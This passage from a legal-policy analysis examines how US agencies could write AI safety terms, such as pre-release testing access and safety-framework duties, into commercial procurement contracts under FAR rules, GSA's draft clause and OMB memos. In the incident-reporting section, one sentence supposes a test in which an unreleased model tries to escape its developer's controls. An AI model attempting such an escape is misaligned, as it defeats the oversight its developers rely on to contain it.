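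GSA would have to defend those terms as customary or argue that leaving them out was not practicable. A clause devoted to severe risk would need the same justification, but the neutrality order would not support any part of it.

### Did the objections about commercial practice work?

Sellers had objected from the start that the clause ignored how the market works. Wiley noted that Schedule contracts typically include the seller's standard licence. The March draft mentioned sellers' commercial agreements only to state that the clause would override them. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) complained that the June version still departed from common commercial practice. Its examples were fairly specific:

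- Software sellers use customer feedback and error reports to improve their products. The clause would bar this where the feedback contained government data or confidential information.
- Cloud companies keep backups for fixed periods. The clause would require them to delete every copy of the government's data when the contract ended.
- Enterprise platforms offer standard export tools, and the Coalition feared that the clause would require special ones.

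The Coalition described these practices without quoting private contracts. That might not matter much in a dispute under the codified text, because GAO expected the agency to support its own term. The overhaul text removes that burden for added clauses, so the Coalition's account of the market is an argument about policy. The Coalition represents companies that would bear the costs, though its point about backups is plausible.

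GSA accepted much of the first round of criticism and, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), presented the June draft as a substantial revision in response to comments. GSA narrowed the licence, capped liability, and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a duty to maximise the use of American models. It added that sellers need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

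GSA did not give way on everything. The clause still takes precedence over the seller's terms, incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the government can test with secret benchmarks, as Alston & Bird reports. In the spring, the Coalition had called these tests a "black box" and wanted GSA to delete them or publish the criteria. The June draft partly addresses that objection. If the government finds that a model breaks the neutrality rules, it must disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding and respond.

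The title of Washington Technology's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) sums up the sellers' reaction. Sellers had won real concessions without filing a protest, mostly by telling GSA that the original terms would drive suppliers away. An agency proposing a safety clause should expect the same pressure even where Part 12 gives sellers no legal power to block it.

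In its August comments, the Coalition attacks the liability that could follow from a bad test result but does not object to the testing right. This does not establish that sellers now accept government benchmarking as normal. GAO held in Smelkinson that silence does not prove a practice, and the Coalition, which got several concessions, may just have chosen its remaining complaints carefully. If GSA adopts the clause, the resulting contracts would not prove much either, because they would be federal ones.

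### Resellers that cannot bind developers

The most persistent objection is that a seller can owe the government duties that only the model's developer can perform, because agencies often buy a model from a reseller or from a consultancy that builds an application on it.

The March draft defined a "Service Provider" as a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system but is not a party to the contract, and made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance. It also provided that the clause would prevail over the Service Provider's own terms. A contract cannot ordinarily change the rights of a company that never agreed to it, so the contractor would have been in breach whenever the Service Provider refused to cooperate.

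The June draft divides the supply chain into four roles. A developer trains the model or makes it available, a system operator hosts it, a system integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product to government users. Each role has its own flowdown clause, a set of terms the contractor must pass on to the company in that role. A reseller that only passes on accounts does not fit neatly into any of the four roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, stress that the duties would reach companies that have no contract with the government.

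GSA also relaxed the contractor's responsibility. The contractor must use due diligence in selecting and overseeing these companies. It can show this by flowing the terms down to them or by getting a suitable representative of each company to state that the company has implemented the requirements.

The Coalition considers both methods impractical. It argues that major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and do not sign separate statements for each customer's contract. BSA, a software industry association, similarly complained that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, also think the June draft leaves part of this problem unsolved.

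The trade association PSC (2026) raised the harder case of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A contractor may use such a model under a public licence without ever contacting the developer. There may be no one to ask for a signature, and a developer that earns nothing from the sale has little reason to give one.

The Coalition somewhat overstates its case when it calls the terms non-negotiable. OpenAI agreed to special terms for federal buyers through Carahsoft, including one that requires the government's consent to material reductions in service. Large developers will evidently change their terms for a customer as big as the federal government. A small integrator with one contract is much less likely to get such changes.

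The June draft would require the contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying any change that "decreases safety guardrails". A reseller that does not test the model and learns about updates from the developer's release notes might never identify such a change, in which case it arguably has nothing to report. The clause therefore gives a reseller little reason to look. If the government reads "overseeing" the developer to include testing each update, the reseller could spend its whole margin on the tests. At 5% of the $240,000 contract, that margin would be $12,000.

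The reseller could also be liable for problems it did not cause. With a 20% cap on decommissioning costs, it could owe $48,000 for bias that the developer trained into the model, four times what it earned on the sale. The Coalition asked GSA to limit liability to problems connected to the contractor's own conduct.

There are also legal grounds for objecting. The court that reviewed DLA's food contracts found a clause irrational because it made distributors guarantee prices that manufacturers controlled. A reseller's promise about a developer's training methods looks similar, although the due-diligence standard makes the June draft easier to defend than the March one. GSA's flowdown clauses might also face a stricter test than the main clause, because the 1994 Act's limit on terms imposed on commercial suppliers has no exception for practicability. GSA could answer that the neutrality terms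 implement an executive order and that a contractor can obtain a statement instead of flowing terms down. But another paragraph of the draft requires the contractor to flow them down, so GSA would need to make the two consistent.

The Coalition suggested letting contractors rely on documents that developers already provide, such as SOC 2 reports and government security authorisations. It also suggested that GSA could excuse contractors that had made reasonable efforts but were refused, or negotiate government terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those that accepted.

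For a safety clause, negotiating directly with developers is the best of these options. Security reports do not cover dangerous capabilities, and excusing the contractor would leave the agency without the testing it wants. The agreement between Anthropic and ordering agencies under the GSA Schedule shows that a developer can contract with the buyer even when a reseller takes the order. A testing right in such an agreement would bind the company that controls the model.

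### How far the testing terms reach severe risks

Under the March draft, agencies could assess the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The contractor had to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically. The tests could assess safety, bias and truthfulness, and the government could add other factors.

The clause would therefore let an agency measure how often a model refused to help with a biological weapon, and it would settle any doubt about whether the seller's ordinary terms allowed such testing. It provides for continued testing, but not for special access to an unreleased model or a version without filters.

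A bad safety score would also have limited consequences. The agency could suspend its use of the model until the seller addressed "performance issues", though the March draft does not specify whether the agency would keep paying in the meantime. Under this clause, a seller could owe decommissioning costs if its model gave partisan answers, but not if it readily explained how to make a nerve agent, because that liability applies only to the neutrality duties.

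The March draft also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a successor model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. The June draft keeps a reasonable-efforts duty for version changes. An agency could use the overlap to run the same safety tests on both versions. But the developer could already have released the new model to everyone else, so the overlap would give the agency time to decide whether to switch but would not guarantee testing before release.

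The incident reporting requirement has even less to do with severe risk. Both drafts borrow the definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, a law on protecting government information and systems. A breach that exposed an agency's prompts would count, but a test in which an unreleased model tried to escape its developer's controls probably would not, unless it threatened the systems or data that the law protects. The Coalition asked GSA to define AI-specific incidents separately, mainly to avoid duplicate reports. Such a definition could cover much more or much less than security breaches.

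The documentation terms largely match what developers already provide. The March draft called for "existing commercial documentation", including system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and limitations. It covered testing methods only where they concerned neutrality. An agency could also request other information it needed to assess the model's risks, but only from existing commercial documents. It probably could not obtain results that the developer had never shared with customers, and the June protection for trade secrets gives the developer another reason to refuse.

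The duty to report weaker guardrails comes closest to a safety-framework clause. The March version applied to changes in guardrails "impacting lawful usage" or the quality of outputs, so a seller could argue that some changes did not count. The June version covers any change that decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, and the notice must explain the change, its purpose and how the seller evaluated it. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include no similar duty to customers.

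The notice duty is not tied to a published framework, however, so a developer that weakened only its framework would not have to notify the agency. If it loosened the current model's guardrails, it would have to explain the change within seven days of identifying it, so the agency's staff might already have used the looser model for a week before receiving the explanation.

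## Which routes add a safety clause without a waiver?

GSA's AI clause depends on GSA's own supplement and, for the neutrality terms, on an executive order. Other agencies can use the same two routes, and there are a few more, some of which avoid a new clause altogether. The routes are easier to compare with actual wording, so suppose an agency is buying 400 accounts directly from a frontier developer and wants two sentences in the contract:

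- Testing access: "At least 30 days before it releases a new version of the model to the public, the Contractor shall give the Government's evaluators access to that version for safety testing."
- Safety framework: "The Contractor shall follow its published safety framework and shall notify the Contracting Officer within five days of any change to it."

The standard terms of the leading developers contain nothing like either sentence. Under the codified text, the agency would therefore have needed a waiver for both. Under the overhaul text, it needs a deviation unless its supplement directs officers to use the clauses. Even if it needs neither, the agency must be able to defend the clause under the 1994 Act. An agency that can use other transaction agreements, which are contracts outside the FAR, can avoid the Part 12 rules by using them.

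### A statute that names commercial contracts

Congress could require agencies to put both sentences in their AI contracts. Clauses that implement a law are in the first of the two groups the 1994 Act allows, and no one may drop them under the overhaul text as inconsistent with customary practice. This is the most secure route, but Congress would have to word the law carefully.

The difficulty comes from another part of the 1994 Act, now 41 U.S.C. 1906, which protects commercial sellers from new procurement rules by requiring the FAR to list the laws that do not apply to commercial contracts. Under the earlier version of the section in OpenJurist's *41 USC 430*, a procurement law enacted after 13 October 1994 goes on the list by default. The government's current list, *Inapplicable Laws*, includes the law that denies contracts to universities that bar military recruiters from campus.

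A law stays off the list of laws that don't apply to commercial contracts if it provides for criminal or civil penalties, or if it refers to section 1906 and provides that the law applies to commercial contracts despite that section. The FAR Council can also keep a law off the list by determining in writing that exempting commercial contracts would not be in the government's best interest.

Suppose Congress wrote only, "Agencies shall obtain pre-release access to the AI models they buy." If the Council took no action, a developer could petition the head of the White House's procurement policy office to list the law as inapplicable. Section 1906, reprinted in FindLaw's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*, would require that official to do so unless the Council made its determination within 60 days. Ordinary subscriptions, which the law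 was presumably meant to cover, would then be exempt.

Like California's SB 53, a federal law that only required developers to have safety frameworks would not add any terms to federal contracts.

This route is also slow. Congress often puts procurement rules in the annual defence authorisation act, so a new requirement could easily take a year or more to pass. The FAR Council would then have to write the clause, or agencies would have to write their own.

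### An executive order

The 1994 Act treats clauses that implement executive orders like clauses that implement laws, and an order needs only the president's signature. The precedent for AI is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance.

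OMB issued the guidance, memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. From that date, agencies had to include contractual requirements on the two principles in every solicitation or order for a large language model. Where practicable, they also had to add the requirements to existing contracts, at the latest before using an option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

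Under OMB's guidance, an agency must request at least the developer's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guidance, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Developers already publish most of this. Agencies may ask for more, such as bias test results, but should avoid requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights. They should also make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A safety order could copy this arrangement.

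The FAR Council did not turn the order into a FAR clause, so agencies had to write their own terms. The Department of Energy put its terms in an acquisition letter, an instruction to its contracting officers. The letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), took effect on 8 May, 289 days after the president signed the order.

Parts of the department's clause look like safety terms. The contractor must describe its pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing if the government asks. It must also give advance written notice of material changes to its "safety policies" that are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of the outputs the government uses. This notice requirement resembles the one in the sample framework sentence, but it probably would not cover a change to a commitment about future models.

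The executive order supports these parts of the clause less than the rest. OMB's memo mentions red-teaming only as a way to protect against bias, and it tells agencies to keep extra requests directly relevant to the two principles. The Department of Energy clause has no such limit, so read literally it covers testing whether the model helps with biological weapons. A developer could argue that this part does not implement the order and therefore has to match commercial practice. The argument would be stronger for subcontractors, because the clause applies to them at every tier and the 1994 Act is stricter about terms imposed on commercial suppliers.

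An agency therefore cannot safely rely on the neutrality order for a general safety clause. It would need an order directing agencies to obtain testing access or require safety frameworks in their contracts for AI models. The FAR Council could then add a clause to the table in section 12.205, as it did with 52.222-90 on discrimination in diversity programmes, and no one could waive the clause as inconsistent with customary commercial practice.

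#### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to submit certain cutting-edge models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The review is voluntary, and the order does not require safety testing or let the government stop a release. Hogan Lovells reports that an earlier draft provided for up to 90 days of access, and that the final order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

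The sample testing sentence specifies the same 30 days, but an agency could hardly claim that a compulsory clause is "required to implement" a voluntary programme. The disclaimer about licensing is less of an obstacle because a purchase condition is not a licence. A developer that does not want to give access can decline the contract and still release its model. Even so, the developer could point out that the president considered what to ask of the industry and chose not to compel anything.

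TechTarget suggests that companies with government contracts may be unofficially required to take part. If contracting officers favoured participants without saying so in the solicitation, a losing developer would have no written term to protest, but it could challenge the award for relying on an undisclosed factor.

The main weakness of this route is that the president who issued an order, or a later one, can revoke it at any time. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The FAR Council also plans to work with the White House to rescind requirements from earlier orders that conflict with the aims of the overhaul, according to the caveat at the end of the *FAR Overhaul* text.

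### An OMB memo without such an order

OMB had already told agencies to test the AI they buy. Its memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 (180 days after 3 April 2025). It does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system.

Agencies must test proposed systems before award "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must also provide for testing afterwards:

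- The agency must be able to monitor and evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness regularly, for example every quarter.
- The vendor must provide the access and time that the agency needs to complete an independent evaluation. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must monitor it closely and require results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.
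- The agency must use test data that it has defined itself, and the vendor should not have access to it.
- The contract must set out the vendor's testing procedures, and must not prevent the agency from sharing the methods or results internally.

OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the previous version if it fails. Agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

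These instructions bind agencies, not sellers, and the 1994 Act allows for laws and executive orders but does not mention memos. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) explains that the memo stems from Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise an earlier memo to fit the new administration's policy of AI dominance. But directing OMB to revise a memo does not require agencies to use a contract clause.

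The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 gives the memo better support. It directs OMB to develop a way to ensure that contracts for AI systems align with government guidance on AI, so an agency could argue that a testing clause based on M-25-22 implements a law. The developer could respond that the Act leaves the content of the terms to OMB and requires no particular clause. It could also respond that, because the Act dates from after 1994, the agency would need to show that section 1906 does not exempt commercial contracts from it.

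Even if the agency won that argument, it would only have satisfied the 1994 Act, and M-25-22 would not be enough to add a clause. The memo does not amend Part 12, and OMB qualified its list of contract terms with the words "consistent with law and government-wide policy". An agency using the codified text still needed a waiver for an unusual testing term, although the memo would have been good evidence of the government's need. An agency using the overhaul text still needs a deviation or a supplement.

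It would not fully cover either sample sentence anyway. The right to "access and time" applies to the system the agency is buying or using, so it might let the agency test a new version before switching to it, but not before the developer releases it to everyone else. The memo does not require a seller to follow a safety framework.

### An agency supplement

The overhaul text makes this route much easier. An agency can write both sentences as clauses in its supplement and direct contracting officers to include them in commercial purchases of frontier models. Section 12.205 then requires no deviation. The instruction should mention commercial purchases expressly, as GSA's June draft does.

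The agency normally can't do this immediately. *Publication of proposed regulations*, 41 U.S.C. 1707, requires public notice of a procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form that relates to spending appropriated funds and has either a significant effect beyond the agency's internal procedures or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. Both sample clauses would probably need notice, since they would require a developer to arrange early access for outside evaluators or put its safety commitments into a contract.

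The agency must publish the proposal in the Federal Register and accept comments for at least 30 days. The rule generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication, or 30 days in compelling circumstances. If "urgent and compelling circumstances" make these requirements impracticable, the agency can waive them and issue a temporary rule immediately. It must label the rule as temporary, accept comments for 30 days, and consider them before making the rule final.

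GSA's June draft, which was open for comment in the Federal Register for 47 days, is an example of compliance. If the Federal Register notice counts as the proposal, a clause could lawfully have taken effect from 16 August. The March draft would have been harder to defend because sellers had only 28 days to comment, even after the extension.

The Energy Department's letter is more vulnerable to challenge. It took effect on the day it was issued and mentions neither a comment period nor urgent circumstances. The department issued it 148 days after OMB's memo, more than twice the usual waiting period, so it would struggle to claim that it lacked time. It might argue instead that it was only carrying out OMB's instructions and that its clause adds little to what contractors already do.

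A seller could also dispute whether an acquisition letter is an "agency supplement to the FAR" under section 12.205. The letter cites the authority of the department's senior procurement executives but no deviation. Its instruction for using the clause lists several kinds of services, including information technology services involving AI systems, but does not mention commercial purchases. An agency that wants to add a safety clause would do better to amend its supplement instead.

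Defence agencies have some extra support for adding a clause. A statute reprinted by CustomsMobile requires the defence supplement to list the defence-specific clause requirements that may apply to commercial contracts, and these can come from "laws, executive orders, or acquisition policies". A civilian agency has no equivalent permission to base a clause on policy alone, so it would have to argue under the 1994 Act that omitting the clause was not practicable.

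A clause in an agency's supplement is also easier to remove than one that implements a statute or an order, because the agency can waive it as inconsistent with customary practice. The clause would apply only to that agency's contracts, although GSA's supplement reaches further because other agencies buy through its Schedules.

Sixty days is a minimum, and GSA's clause does not seem to be final nine months after the first draft.

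### A requirement in the description of what the agency buys

Contracting officers do not need a deviation to describe the product they want, so an officer might move the sample sentences from the list of clauses to the schedule of supplies and services and call them requirements. M-25-22 lends some support to this approach because it strongly favours contracts that define the performance an agency needs.

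One objection is that moving a duty into the product description does not make it a description of the product. This objection was very strong under the codified text, because the limit on unusual terms covered "any additional terms or conditions". GAO also did not exempt service features. In the Verizon case, the free option to switch off roaming described the phone service at least as much as it described the carrier's duties, but GAO still looked for evidence that the option was customary.

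The overhaul text leaves more room for safety requirements because it bars only "provisions or clauses". But section 3307(b) of the U.S. Code still applies, so a requirement should describe a function, a level of performance or a physical characteristic. A simple test is whether someone could inspect what the developer delivered and tell if it met the requirement.

A minimum refusal rate passes, because the agency can measure it on its own accounts. The testing-access sentence fails, because it concerns a version that the developer has not delivered and may never sell to the agency. The framework sentence also fails, because two developers could deliver identical models while only one followed its framework, and inspecting the accounts would not show which one did.

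Some of what the agency wants can survive an honest rewrite:

- For testing access, the schedule could specify that "the service includes a preview environment in which Government users can use each new version for 30 days before it replaces their current version". This describes a feature of the service. The agency would pay for the preview, so testing it would not be testing before tender.
- For the safety framework, the schedule could require that "the service uses only models for which the developer has published the results of tests for biological and cyber risks". The agency can check this on the developer's website, though a developer could fairly call it a duty to test and publish.

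The preview gives the agency time to test the new version before its staff depend on it, but the public may already have been using that version for a month. The developer would also have to keep the old version running for 400 accounts, and it may refuse or charge for this. The publication requirement is weaker than the original sentence because it does not stop the developer from abandoning the rest of its framework.

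This route takes no longer than the purchase itself. The agency must still define its needs so that commercial products can meet them, and a developer could protest that the requirement restricts competition without good reason.

### An evaluation factor

The agency can reward early access instead of requiring it. Officers may tailor the evaluation provision to the purchase without regard to customary practice. Under OMB's neutrality memo, agencies can use vendors' disclosures more broadly in choosing a winner if the solicitation includes the relevant factors. The Energy Department already tells its officers to include evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability".

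Suppose the agency scores technical merit out of 100 and reserves 10 points for safety testing arrangements. One developer offers evaluators 30 days with each new version before release and gets all 10 points. Another offers nothing and gets none, but its model scores five points higher on the agency's tasks and costs $40,000 less. The second developer could still win, which makes the factor hard to challenge as a disguised requirement but also means the agency may get no pre-release access.

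If the first developer wins, the agency has to put the offer into the contract, or it will have paid for a promise it can't enforce. Under the codified text, a term the seller volunteered was still an additional term, so a cautious officer would have wanted a waiver. Under the overhaul text, the officer can argue that the seller's own promise is not an "other clause" that the agency has included. This reading is reasonable, but less so if the solicitation supplied the exact wording and invited developers to accept it.

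The framework sentence fits less naturally as a factor, because the technical factor concerns the product and a company-wide policy is weak evidence of how a particular model performs. The agency would need to explain the connection. For example, the framework might commit the developer to test each update before customers receive it, which would matter to an agency that relies on the model every day.

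This route also takes no extra time before award. It works only when developers are competing for the contract and at least one of them wants the points.

### A term that the seller offers or accepts

A developer can also agree to a safety term without any evaluation factor. Part 12 lets agencies buy software on the seller's own licence, and agencies and sellers already negotiate changes to those licences, as OpenAI's special terms for federal buyers show. If the developer adds a testing right to its government terms, the agency accepts the seller's licence rather than inserting its own clause. That is the strongest argument for this route under either text, although the FAR refers to licences "customarily provided to the public", and a term written for one agency hardly fits that description.

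Some developers may be willing because they already give the government similar access. Lawfare reports that by 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in testing agreements with CAISI, which had reported completing more than 40 assessments. The department also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for AI testing.

A developer would have good reason to refuse separate access for every agency that buys a few hundred accounts. It might more readily accept a sentence such as "The Contractor shall maintain its testing agreement with CAISI for the term of this contract." The agency would not get the results automatically, but the sentence would make a voluntary arrangement a contractual duty, and it would add almost no burden for the developer unless it wanted to withdraw.

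The agreed term is safer in the schedule than in the developer's online terms, which the developer may be able to revise without the agency's consent. But a government duty in the schedule looks more like a term the agency added, so the officer should keep a record showing that the developer proposed or freely accepted it.

Negotiation might take a few days or several weeks. An agency spending $240,000 a year has little leverage over a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions, and if the contracting officer makes the term a condition of award, the seller is no longer volunteering it. GSA has a better chance because it negotiates for many agencies at once.

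### The two sentences on each route

The table shows whether the agency could include each sentence without a waiver under the codified text, or without a deviation under the overhaul text.

| Route | Testing access: codified | Testing access: overhaul | Safety framework: codified | Safety framework: overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute requiring the clause in commercial contracts | Yes, through the FAR's clause list | Yes, once the clause is in the 12.205 table or a supplement | Yes, through the FAR's clause list | Yes, once the clause is in the 12.205 table or a supplement |
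| New executive order requiring the clause | Yes, through the FAR's clause list | Yes, once the clause is in the 12.205 table or a supplement | Yes, through the FAR's clause list | Yes, once the clause is in the 12.205 table or a supplement |
| The 2025 neutrality order and the June 2026 order | No | No; the 2026 review is voluntary | No | No; at most, notice of changes that affect neutrality or accuracy |
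| M-25-22 alone | No, but it helps to show need | No | No | No |
| Agency supplement | Probably not, unless the file also supported a waiver | Yes, after notice and comment | Probably not, unless the file also supported a waiver | Yes, after notice and comment |
| Requirement in the schedule | No | Doubtful as written; a preview before the agency switches versions is safer | No | Doubtful as written; a minimum test score is safer |
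| Evaluation factor | Yes for scoring; the resulting promise may need a waiver | Yes for scoring; probably yes for a promise the seller wrote | Yes for scoring if tied to the product; the promise may need a waiver | Yes for scoring if tied to the product; probably yes for a promise the seller wrote |
| Seller's own offer | Arguable | Probably yes | Arguable | Probably yes |

Timing may decide which of these routes an agency can use. Suppose it is early December 2026 and the agency wants to award the contract on 31 March 2027. To have a supplement clause in force by then, it would have to publish the proposed clause by 30 January and issue the solicitation well before the clause took effect. The agency could instead issue the solicitation in January, with an evaluation factor for early access and a preview environment in the schedule, while it takes comments on the supplement.

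If the agency adopts the clause later in 2027, it could ask the developer to accept it before extending the contract for a second year, as OMB told agencies to do with the neutrality terms. The developer could refuse, but the agency would not yet have committed to the second year.
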